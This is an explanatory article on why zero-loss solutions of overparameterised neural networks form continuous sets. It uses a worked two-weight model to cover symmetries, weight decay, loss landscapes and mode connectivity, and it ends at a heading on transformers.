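# The continuum of optima in neural networks, and how initialisation and optimiser determine which one training finds

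## Loss minima, training and the distribution over trained networks

An artificial neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Training searches for weights that make the outputs match a collection of examples, the training data. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than the training data can determine, so infinitely many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. Which setting a training run reaches depends on the random initial weights and the rule used to update them, and a second run with new random numbers usually reaches a different one. Two such networks can give the same output for every training example but different outputs for a new photograph, so the difference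 between them matters in practice.

### How training works

In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) distinguishes between an architecture and a neural network, which everyday usage conflates. An architecture is a fixed layout of operations that turns any setting of the weights into a function from inputs to outputs. A neural network is an architecture together with one particular setting of the weights.

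The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss their targets. It is usually a sum over the training examples, for instance of squared errors. A sum of squares cannot be negative, and the zero-loss set contains all the weight settings that bring it to zero and so fit the training data perfectly.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one slope per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent (GD) steps the opposite way, again and again:

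new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. "Fastest" means fastest per unit of distance moved, and Miani points out that the rule implicitly uses ordinary straight-line distance between weight settings. A different measure of distance would give a different downhill direction, and possibly a different endpoint. Gradient flow is the limit of GD as the steps become infinitely small. The weights then follow a smooth curve whose velocity is minus the gradient, which is much easier to analyse than a sequence of jumps.

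GD computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step, which takes a lot of computation when the set is large. As *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains, practitioners therefore mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes using small batches as a compromise between single-example steps, which take little computation, and full steps, which are more stable. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

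The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the loss's shape near a point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue of zero means the loss has no curvature in that direction, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

### A model with two weights

Real networks have too many weights for anyone to follow a training run by hand. A network with two weights, a and b, already has a continuum of solutions. Its prediction for an input x is the product abx, and its training data are the single point x = 1, y = 1. Half the squared error gives the loss

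L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

This loss is a standard test case in the theory of training. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, uses it as the smallest model that shows how a network can split one number between two factors. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, treats it as the scalar case of a larger family of factorisation problems.

The zero-loss set is the hyperbola ab = 1. It has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. They are mirror images, since flipping both signs leaves the product alone, so the positive branch is enough to study. Every point on it has the form

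a = exp(t), b = exp(−t)

for exactly one real number t, which serves as the name of the solution. At t = 0 the weights are equal, a = b = 1. At t = 1 they are about 2.72 and 0.37, and at t = −1 the same two values change places. The continuum is no peculiarity of so small a model: Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that the zero-loss set of an overparameterised network is generally a smooth, continuous one.

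Write r = ab − 1 for the error. The slopes of the loss are rb with respect to a and ra with respect to b, so one step of GD is

a → a − ηrb, b → b − ηra.

With η = 0.1, a run that starts at a = 2, b = 1 has an initial error of 1 and a loss of 0.5. The first step moves the weights to a = 1.9, b = 0.8, which gives a product of 1.52 and a loss of about 0.135. The second moves them to about a = 1.86, b = 0.70 and reduces the loss to 0.046. The weights converge to about a = 1.81, b = 0.55, where t ≈ 0.59. Infinitely small steps would have kept a² − b² at its starting value of 3 and ended at t ≈ 0.60. A run from a = 1, b = 2 ends at t ≈ −0.59 and one from a = b = 0.5 ends at t = 0, so all three runs reach zero loss but find different solutions.

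The slopes are also zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½. Moon lists the origin as the only stationary point off the hyperbola. It is a saddle because the loss nearby is lower where a and b have the same sign and higher where they have opposite signs. A training run that started exactly there would never move, but a random start almost never lands on a single point.

On the hyperbola the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), with eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss is constant. The other eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the curvature across the valley and equals exp(2t) + exp(−2t), or 2 cosh(2t). It is 2 at t = 0 and about 7.5 at t = 1 or t = −1. Solutions with identical loss can therefore differ greatly in sharpness, which matters once the steps are finite or noisy.

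### Training as a random draw

Training uses random numbers to draw the starting weights and shuffle the data, among other things. Software generates these numbers from a seed, a single integer that fixes the whole sequence, so a new seed gives a different network. The solution distribution is the probability of each trained network over repeated training runs with new random choices. It depends on the architecture, the data, the distribution of starting weights, the optimiser and its settings, and the rule for when to stop.

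The two-weight model has only one training example, so there is no data order to shuffle. Plain GD is also deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the starting point. The probability that the final t lies in a given interval is therefore the probability of drawing a starting point from which GD ends in that interval. If the initial a and b are drawn independently from the same distribution, the distribution of t must be symmetric about 0, because swapping the two weights only changes t to −t. This symmetry does not determine how wide the distribution is.

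For networks of realistic size, the evidence comes from repeated runs. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments on image classifiers and time-series forecasters 100 times each, changing only the seed. The scores often did not follow a bell curve, especially in forecasting, where unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common as in image classification. Coakley and Gundersen cite work by Summers and Dinneen in which even changing one weight by the smallest amount that machine precision allows led to substantial differences in performance.

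Two other studies tried to separate the sources of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs in each of three conditions for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would be about 0.0105, although five runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. *The FID Lottery* (2026) finds the same pattern in an image generator, using a score that compares generated images with real ones. Starting weights alone reproduced 67 per cent of the full spread between seeds, data order alone 51 per cent, and the random noise that this kind of model adds during training 77 per cent. The sources overlap, so assigning each its own share of the variation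 makes little sense.

*The FID Lottery* also includes a control in which 24 runs shared every seed and differed only in the order in which several processors added up rounded numbers. The final weights still differed by about 5 to 6 per cent of their length, and by 33 per cent in one run. These rounding effects accounted for little of the spread in scores, so the weights can differ a good deal while performance hardly changes. A histogram of scores therefore gives at best partial information about the distribution of solutions.

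### Weights and functions

The solution that training finds can mean either the weights or the function they compute. Every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 gives the same function, f(x) = x, so the solution distribution over weights may spread across the whole range of t while the distribution over functions is concentrated on that one function.

Larger networks have the same redundancy. Many of them use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) notes that multiplying one layer of such a network by a positive constant and dividing the next layer by the same constant does not change the function. In the two-weight case, this means multiplying a by c and dividing b by c, which shifts t by the logarithm of c. *Why flatness does and does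 not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) calls the set of all weight settings that compute a given function a "neutral space", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

Miani distinguishes this kind of redundancy from one that arises because the data are finite. If the small model has a third weight c, its prediction becomes abx + c, and fitting the data point requires only that ab + c = 1. The settings (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both satisfy this, but the first computes f(x) = x and the second returns 1 for every input, so at x = 2 they predict 2 and 1. Here the position on the zero-loss set affects predictions in a way that the training loss can't reveal.

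The probability that training finds a given function is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated these probabilities for two-class classifiers. They fixed a training set and a test set, and counted two networks as the same function if both fitted the training set and gave identical labels on the test set. They then trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, stopped each after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each pattern of test labels appeared. These frequencies estimate the solution distribution over functions. The definition is coarse, since two networks that agree on the test set may differ elsewhere, but without some coarsening almost no function would appear twice.

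Converting a distribution over weights into one over functions can also move its peak. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) gives a small regression example in which the most probable weights produce a visibly different curve from the most probable function. The phrase "the most probable solution" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether we mean weights or functions.

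### Bayes' rule

Bayesian statistics offers a different way to put probabilities on weights, one that involves no training at all. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weights before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given setting w of the weights were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are known:

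P(w | data) = P(data | w) × P(w) / P(data)

The denominator is the same for every w and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

If each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise, the squared-error loss is the negative log-likelihood, up to scale and an added constant. A penalty such as weight decay corresponds to the negative log of the prior, which for weight decay is a Gaussian centred on zero. Miani concludes that minimising the penalised loss means finding the single most probable setting of the weights. This gives much less information than the full posterior, which assigns probability to every setting.

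In the two-weight model the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let the noise have variance σ², so that the likelihood is proportional to exp(−L/σ²). Everywhere on the hyperbola L is zero, and the likelihood takes the same, maximal value. Now give a and b independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance s². The prior density is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2s²), which on the hyperbola equals exp(−cosh(2t)/s²). Areas in the (a, b) plane carry over without distortion to the coordinates ab and t, so no correction factor appears. As the noise shrinks to nothing, the posterior on the positive branch becomes

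P(t | data) ∝ exp(−cosh(2t)/s²).

With s = 1, the balanced solution t = 0 has about sixteen times the probability density of t = 1. With s = 3, the ratio is about 1.4. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the prior. A flat prior over the whole plane would make t uniform over an infinite line, which is not a probability distribution.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, state the general result that if a prior puts all its mass where the likelihood is constant, the posterior equals the prior. Mingard and colleagues use a likelihood equal to one for functions that match every training label and zero for the rest. Their posterior is the distribution that remains after drawing weights from the prior and discarding every draw that does not match every training label.

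Gradient descent takes one random start and moves it downhill until the loss is close to zero, rather than drawing many sets of weights and discarding those that don't fit. This procedure also produces a distribution over t, but nothing in its definition makes that distribution match the formula above, or the posterior from any prior a statistician would have chosen beforehand. The data point fixes only the product ab, and every point on the hyperbola fits it equally well, so something other than the data must determine t.

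## Why zero-loss solutions form continuous sets

The hyperbola ab = 1 is a curve because the model has two weights and its single data point gives only one equation for them. The same comparison of weights with equations applies to networks of any size, and the surplus of weights accounts for most of the freedom in a heavily overparameterised one. Symmetry is a second source of freedom, since some changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged whatever the data. Both explanations describe the same curve in the two-weight model, but they differ in larger networks because more data can supply the missing equations but cannot remove a symmetry.

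### Counting equations

A network has zero loss when its weights w satisfy one equation, f(w, x) = y, for each number y it must reproduce. One smooth equation in three-dimensional space usually describes a surface, and a second usually reduces it to a curve. Similarly, d equations on n weights usually leave a set of dimension n − d.

Subtracting the number of data points from the number of weights gives the wrong dimension when the equations are not independent, and it does not show whether they have a solution. The three-weight model abx + c illustrates both problems. With one data point, x = 1, y = 1, its solutions form the two-dimensional surface ab + c = 1. A second point, x = 2, y = 2, adds the equation 2ab + c = 2. Together the equations force c = 0 and ab = 1, so the solutions form the earlier hyperbola, of dimension 3 − 2 = 1. A third point, x = 3, y = 3, leaves the hyperbola unchanged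 because every point on it already satisfies 3ab + c = 3, although the subtraction now gives dimension 0. If the third target is 3.01 instead, no weights fit all three points.

The solutions can also fail to form a smooth set. If the target in the two-weight model is 0 rather than 1, the solutions satisfy ab = 0 and form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Any nonzero target, however close to zero, gives a smooth hyperbola.

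Cooper's 2018 theorem applies to a network with n weights and d training examples, where n is larger than d. It assumes that the outputs depend smoothly on the weights, that no two inputs are the same, and that the loss is a sum of squared errors. Then, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the targets, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth set of dimension n − d. The proof treats the d errors as a map from the n-dimensional space of weights to d-dimensional space. A value of this map is regular if the gradients of the d errors are linearly independent at every weight setting that produces it. Near such a setting, d of the weights can be solved for in terms of the other n − d, so the solutions form a smooth set of that dimension. Sard's theorem states that almost every value is regular. If zero is not a regular value, there is a regular value arbitrarily close to it, and shifting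 the targets by the difference makes zero regular.

Cooper shows that solutions exist for a more specific kind of network. A feedforward network passes its input through successive layers of units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias (also counted as a weight here), and applies a fixed function called the activation. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Cooper assumes that the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and that the activation is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones. This excludes the ordinary ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but allows a ReLU with the corner rounded off.

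The construction then fits the examples one at a time. It projects the inputs onto a line where they all take different values and puts them in order. It chooses the biases so that the first hidden unit is active for every example, the second for every example except the first, and so on. It can then set the first unit's outgoing weight to fit the first example, the second unit's to fit the second example without changing the output for the first, and so on for the remaining examples. This width is sufficient but not always necessary, since the three-weight model fits two points with a single hidden unit.

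When a network has k outputs, each example supplies k equations. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, gives the dimension of the zero-loss set as n − kd for n weights and d examples. Counting biases as weights, a network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 300 units and 3 outputs has 11 × 300 weights into the hidden layer and 301 × 3 out of it, or 4,203 in all. A training set of 100 examples gives 300 equations, so the zero-loss set has dimension 3,903. A second hidden layer of 300 units would add 90,300 weights and no equations, raising the dimension to 94,203.

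Some of these directions come from the last layer. The outputs are linear in that layer's weights, and each output has 301 weights but only 100 training examples to fit. At least 201 independent changes to those weights therefore leave all 100 training outputs the same, which gives at least 603 directions across the three outputs. These changes generally do alter the outputs for inputs outside the training set. The argument doesn't require the loss to be zero, and Cooper uses it to show that a network whose hidden layers are all wider than the number of examples has no isolated local minima.

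The count also determines how many directions have zero curvature at a solution. If the gradients of the errors are linearly independent there, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue for each of the d equations and n − d zero eigenvalues. On the hyperbola, the eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0.

### Rescaling, permutation and attention

Unlike moving along the 603 directions above, rescaling ReLU layers preserves the output for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe this rescaling for individual units in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so each hidden unit can have its own factor c. A layer of 300 units therefore gives a 300-dimensional family of networks that all compute the same function.

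Other activations give larger or smaller families. If the units are linear, any invertible matrix followed by its inverse can be inserted between two layers without changing the network's output, which gives a family of h² dimensions for a layer of h units. Tanh only allows flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, which gives a separate equivalent solution rather than a continuum.

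Permutation also produces separate copies of a solution. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 300 units has 300! arrangements, but two units cannot be swapped halfway.

If the 4,203-weight network uses ReLUs, its zero-loss set still has dimension 3,903 near a typical solution, and rescaling accounts for 300 of those dimensions. Zhao and colleagues report a theorem that, for ReLU networks whose layers are all wider than the input, rescaling and permutation are the only symmetries in some region of weight space with positive volume. For solutions in that region, moving along the other 3,603 dimensions changes the function somewhere outside the training data. Elsewhere, a ReLU network can have more symmetries. For example, if a unit is never active, its incoming weights can change without changing the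 function, as long as the unit stays inactive.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have larger symmetry families. Their attention heads compute how much information each position in a text takes from the others. A value matrix transforms this information and an output matrix transforms it again, with only an average over positions in between. The function depends only on the product of the two matrices, just as the two-weight model depends only on ab. We can therefore insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the function. For a head with 128 internal dimensions, this gives 128², or 16,384, degrees of freedom.

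The query and key matrices, which determine how strongly two positions interact, have the same freedom in the original design. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that rotary position encoding, now common in large models, removes most of it. This method places a rotation between the two matrices, with angles that depend on the distance between the positions. The only changes that still cancel are a rotation and a rescaling of each pair of coordinates, so the freedom has 128 dimensions instead of 16,384. Some models also let several heads share their keys and values. All the heads in such a group must then undergo the same rotation between value and output (*GaugeQuant*, 2026), so the model has fewer independent families.

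### Splitting a unit

A network with more units than its task requires has another kind of freedom. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. Replacing it with two units that both have incoming weights w, and whose outgoing weights add up to a, leaves the function unchanged. The possible ways to divide a between the two units form a line in weight space. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function.

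Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, combine these two freedoms to join the permuted copies. Suppose unit 1 has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, and unit 2 is a spare with incoming weights v and outgoing weight 0. Unit 2's incoming weights can move from v to w without changing the function, because its outgoing weight is 0. Both units now have the same incoming weights, so the outgoing weight can shift gradually from unit 1 to unit 2, with the total kept at a. Unit 1 then has outgoing weight 0, so its incoming weights can move to v. The two units have now exchanged places, and the function stayed the same throughout.

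Their theorem covers smooth activations but not ReLUs, whose rescaling would need separate treatment. It assumes that the smallest network able to reach zero loss has a unique solution up to permutation. If this network has a single hidden layer of r units, it has r! isolated solutions. Adding one unit joins them all into a single connected set, and in a deeper network adding one unit to each hidden layer does the same. The set consists of intersecting flat pieces, 12 of them when a two-unit solution gains a third unit and 60 when a three-unit solution gains a fourth. This may be one reason low-loss paths often exist between separately trained networks.

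Gradient training ends at such points, at least in small experiments. Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a fixed "teacher" network of 4 hidden units and trained 50 "student" networks of 10 hidden units to match it. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group whose outgoing weights summed to zero. Of the units in such groups, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero on their own and 54 cancelled in pairs.

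Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, use a six-weight model to show how these families relate to the equation count. The model takes two inputs and adds two exponential units, each with two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. The target function is a single exponential. With d examples, where d is less than six, the count gives a zero-loss set of dimension 6 − d. With three examples, the set is three-dimensional, and most of the weights in it produce the wrong function. The weights that produce the right function form a line, on which both units contribute to the output, and two planes, on which one unit produces the whole output and the other has outgoing weight zero.

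More examples eliminate the solutions that compute the wrong function but leave the line and the planes intact. Luo and colleagues expect only correct solutions to remain with six or more examples. For each of the three pieces, some sample size below six is already enough to ensure that every zero-loss setting close to that piece computes the target function. With six or more examples, the equation count would predict isolated points at most, but it applies to generic targets, and targets generated by a smaller network are not generic. A little noise in the targets would generally destroy the line and the planes.

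### Isolated minima and weight decay

A student with no spare units can have isolated solutions. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies ReLU students and teachers with all outgoing weights fixed at 1. The loss is the squared error averaged over Gaussian inputs, which amounts to unlimited data. The teacher's incoming weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one. If student and teacher both have n units, the student has exactly n! global minima, one for each order of the units, and the curvature at each is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. With one more unit, the student can split a teacher unit's weight vector v into αv and (1 − α)v for any α between 0 and 1, so the minima form a continuum.

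The extra unit also makes the loss non-convex arbitrarily close to the minima. The same is true of the two-weight model, because its valley floor is curved. At a = b = 1.1, just beyond the hyperbola, its Hessian has eigenvalues of about 2.63 and −0.21.

The minima are isolated only because the outgoing weights are fixed. If these are trained too, rescaling turns each of the n! points into an n-dimensional family. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, again with unlimited data. For D inputs, R teacher units and M student units, the zero-loss set contains flat pieces of dimension (M − R)(D + 1), because each spare unit can have an outgoing weight of zero and D + 1 arbitrary incoming parameters. With 10 inputs, 5 teacher units and 20 student units, these pieces have 165 dimensions in a 240-dimensional weight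 space.

Weight decay removes the rescaling families, because their members have different sums of squared weights. In the two-weight model, it adds the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss. For a given product ab, this penalty is smallest when a and b have equal size. For λ below 1, the continuum therefore shrinks to two minima, a = b = √(1 − λ) and a = b = −√(1 − λ). The model no longer fits the data exactly at either one. With λ = 0.1, both weights have size about 0.95 and their product is 0.9 instead of 1.

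In larger networks, some continuous families remain even with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. For example, a ReLU unit can be split into two copies, with all the weights of the first multiplied by √θ and all those of the second by √(1 − θ), for any θ between 0 and 1. The copies contribute fractions θ and 1 − θ of the original output, and their squared weights add up to the original total, so the penalty is the same for every θ. Rotations between the value and output matrices of an attention head also preserve the sum of squares. In 128 dimensions, these rotations form a family with 8,128 dimensions, about half as many as without the penalty.

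Araya and colleagues study an idealised form of weight decay, which selects the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit perfectly. They prove that the selected solutions form a bounded set, whereas the rescaling families extend to infinity. A bounded set can still be continuous, as the split ReLU shows. They also consider the path norm, a penalty that multiplies the sizes of the weights along each path through the network and adds up the products. Rescaling doesn't change these products, so this penalty doesn't remove the rescaling families.

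### Cross-entropy

Classifiers are usually trained on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is zero only if that probability is exactly 1, which is impossible with finite weights and the usual output function. Cooper's theorem covers losses built from powers of the errors, so it does not apply to cross-entropy.

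Suppose the two-weight model is used for two-class classification and assigns the correct class probability 1/(1 + exp(−ab)). Its loss is then ln(1 + exp(−ab)), which is about 0.31 at ab = 1, 0.0067 at ab = 5 and 0.000045 at ab = 10. Training can always reduce the loss further by increasing ab. The same holds for any network with an ordinary linear last layer once it classifies every training example correctly, because scaling up that layer raises the probability of every correct class. The zero-loss set is therefore empty, and the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound.

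We can still move along any hyperbola ab = constant without changing the loss. Correct classification requires only that a and b have the same sign, so the settings that achieve it fill two quadrants of the plane rather than a curve.

The loss again has a minimum at finite weights if the targets are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A target of 0.731 for the first class gives ab ≈ 1, the original hyperbola, but the minimum loss is now positive. For K classes, each example gives K − 1 equations instead of K, because adding the same number to all K outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged. Weight decay also restores a minimum at finite weights when the labels are certain (probabilities of 0 or 1), but in the two-weight model the minima are again isolated points.

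### Large language models

Large language models also train on cross-entropy, and their loss usually stays well above zero even on their training data. One reason is that the same text can continue in different ways. If two words each follow a certain passage half the time, no prediction from that passage alone can bring the average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. Another reason is the amount of data. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 20 predictions per weight, so counting equations gives no reason to expect a continuum of perfect fits.

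There is little direct evidence from very large models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the Hessian eigenvalues of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a collection of Wikipedia text, and finds large negative ones. A zero-loss minimum cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the paper concludes that the model has not memorised this text. But the details of the model's training data are not public, and the paper calls the result only indicative.

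The exact symmetries still hold, because they preserve the function at any loss. Every setting of a transformer's weights, trained or not, belongs to a continuous family of settings that give identical predictions. In the two-weight model, the corresponding families are the hyperbolas ab = p for all values of p, including values at which the model fits badly.

Language models also have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) describes a small language model trained to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 217, and most of the others were close to zero. Near a minimum, moving 0.01 along the sharpest direction would raise the loss by about 0.011, while moving the same distance along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 would raise it by only 0.0000005. Results from such a simple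 task are weak evidence about language models in general. Meterez and colleagues studied a more realistic model with 150 million weights. They found that a quadratic approximation to its loss could predict training over stretches of up to a tenth of the run, and that the pattern of small eigenvalues depended on the batch size, the optimiser and the stage of training.

Symmetry accounts for some of this flatness. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that at certain highly symmetric weight settings, the Hessian of a ReLU network with hidden layers of width h has on the order of h² zero eigenvalues, whatever the data. For other activations, the guaranteed number is at least on the order of h. The remaining nearly flat directions have no such guarantee. The loss may curve upwards farther along them, which is one reason to use measures such as the local learning coefficient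 that do not rely on the Hessian alone. Moving along these directions can also change the model's predictions on new text while barely changing its training loss.

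## How different optima are connected and whether they compute different functions

Counting equations gives the dimension of the zero-loss set near one solution, but doesn't show whether two separately trained networks lie on the same connected piece of it. In the two-weight model, two solutions are connected only if they lie on the same branch of the hyperbola. All solutions with positive weights share one branch, but every path from a = b = 1 to a = b = −1 passes through a point where ab = 0 and the loss is ½.

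A second hidden unit lets the first change branches while the loss stays at zero. Suppose the prediction is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. The second unit's weights can grow to 1 while the first unit's shrink to 0. The first unit's weights can then move from 0 to −1 while the second unit's return to 0. Both steps can keep a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ equal to 1. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, use the same kind of exchange through a spare unit to explain why large networks trained separately are connected.

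### Finding a low-loss path

Two groups found such paths independently in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) hold two trained networks fixed and join them by two straight segments that meet at a movable bend. The bend is a full setting of the weights and starts halfway between the networks. They lower the average loss along the path by repeatedly picking a random point on it, computing the gradient of the loss there, and moving the bend to reduce that loss.

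On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the test error rose to 90 per cent along the straight line between two copies of VGG-16, an image classifier. Guessing would give the same error. Along the bent path, the error stayed nearly constant. This path isn't unique, since two searches between the same pair of networks found bends 29.6 apart, while the networks themselves were 50 apart.

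Draxler and colleagues connect two trained networks with a chain of intermediate networks instead of a path with a single bend. Each intermediate network moves to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it doesn't slide towards either end. The algorithm adds networks wherever the loss between neighbours is too high. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier whose shortcut connections skip layers, the average training loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.016 at the trained networks and 0.032 at the highest point of the path, compared with 2.3 before training. The test error rose by about half a percentage point. The paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The training loss of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.043 to 0.298, and its test error from 30.3 to 32.4 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because a better search might find a lower path.

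Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found multi-dimensional low-loss regions that connect many trained networks at once (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, 2021).

### The barrier on a straight line

Most later work asks a stricter question, which is whether the straight line between two networks has low loss. The loss barrier between weight settings A and B is the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

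L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1 − λ)L(B)].

The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a weighted average of the two networks' weights. The bracket is the same weighted average of their losses. Some papers subtract the plain average of the two losses instead, which makes no difference when the losses are equal. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

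In the two-weight model, the barrier between two solutions on the positive branch can be calculated exactly. If their values of t differ by d, the loss on the line between them peaks at the midpoint, where the product ab is cosh²(d/2), so the barrier is ½ sinh⁴(d/2). It is about 0.08 for the earlier runs that ended at t ≈ 0.59 and t ≈ −0.59, and about 86 for t = 2 and t = −2. Although these barriers separate them, all these solutions compute the same function, f(x) = x, and rescaling one solution to the other's value of t removes the barrier.

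*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier can also grow without limit in certain multilayer linear networks, even after some permutations of the units. It suggests that the barriers seen in practice are smaller because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima. In the two-weight model, runs that end within 0.1 of t = 0 have barriers of at most 0.00005 between them.

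### Permuting the units first

The order of the hidden units can also create a barrier. A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute |x| exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Networks A and B both do this with outgoing weights of 1, but A has incoming weights 1 and −1, while B has −1 and 1. Averaging their weights makes both incoming weights 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. With training inputs 1 and −1, half the sum of squared errors is 0 for A and B but 1 for the averaged network. Swapping B's two units turns it into A, which removes the barrier.

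Random initialisation and gradient training treat all units of a layer alike, so two runs that develop the same units will usually have them in different orders. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that if a network is sufficiently wide, the units of most solutions SGD finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of these solutions. They did not include rescaling because SGD tends to balance each unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

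Entezari and colleagues' evidence was indirect, because a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ permutations, too many to try. They took one trained network, shuffled its units at random, and measured the barriers between the shuffled copies. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, these barriers resembled the ones between networks trained from different seeds. The conjecture predicts this similarity, but it could have other causes. Their proof covers only wide networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation.

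*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) describes three practical ways to search for the permutation. The fastest, weight matching, uses only the networks' weights and no data. It takes one layer at a time and pairs each unit of network A with a unit of network B so that their incoming and outgoing weights agree as closely as possible overall, then repeats this across the layers until the pairings stop changing. This takes seconds to minutes. A second method pairs units that respond similarly to the training examples, and a third, slower method adjusts the permutation to reduce the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. All three removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits, and weight matching also removed it between wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

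Permutation did not remove the barrier in every case. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the barrier fell by 67 per cent. A substantial barrier also remained for narrow networks and for networks early in training. These failures don't rule out a suitable permutation, but Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation connects. So if the conjecture holds, it holds because of which solutions SGD finds, not because of the architecture alone.

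In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) doubt that permuting units removes the loss barrier between trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. They report that a notable barrier remained after permutation, and that SGD seemed to reach "a genuinely diverse set of solutions" at large learning rates. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, Benzing and colleagues also found that a permutation computed from two trained networks can connect the same networks' starting weights. This suggests that the starting weights influence which role each unit ends up with.

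Even if permutation can align every pair of trained networks, they may not all share a single low-loss region. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that network B may need one ordering of its neurons to line up with A and another to line up with C. For all the networks to share a region, one ordering of each would have to work for all the others at once. The paper finds that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, but its evidence for a single shared region is preliminary.

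A zero barrier between very wide networks is weak evidence that they contain the same units in a different order. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the networks can be enough for their average to perform as well as the originals, without any permutation. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Zhan, Li and Wu, reports that in two-layer ReLU networks trained to match a teacher network, the barrier left after permutation falls, rises and falls again as width increases, a pattern called double descent.

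### Transformers

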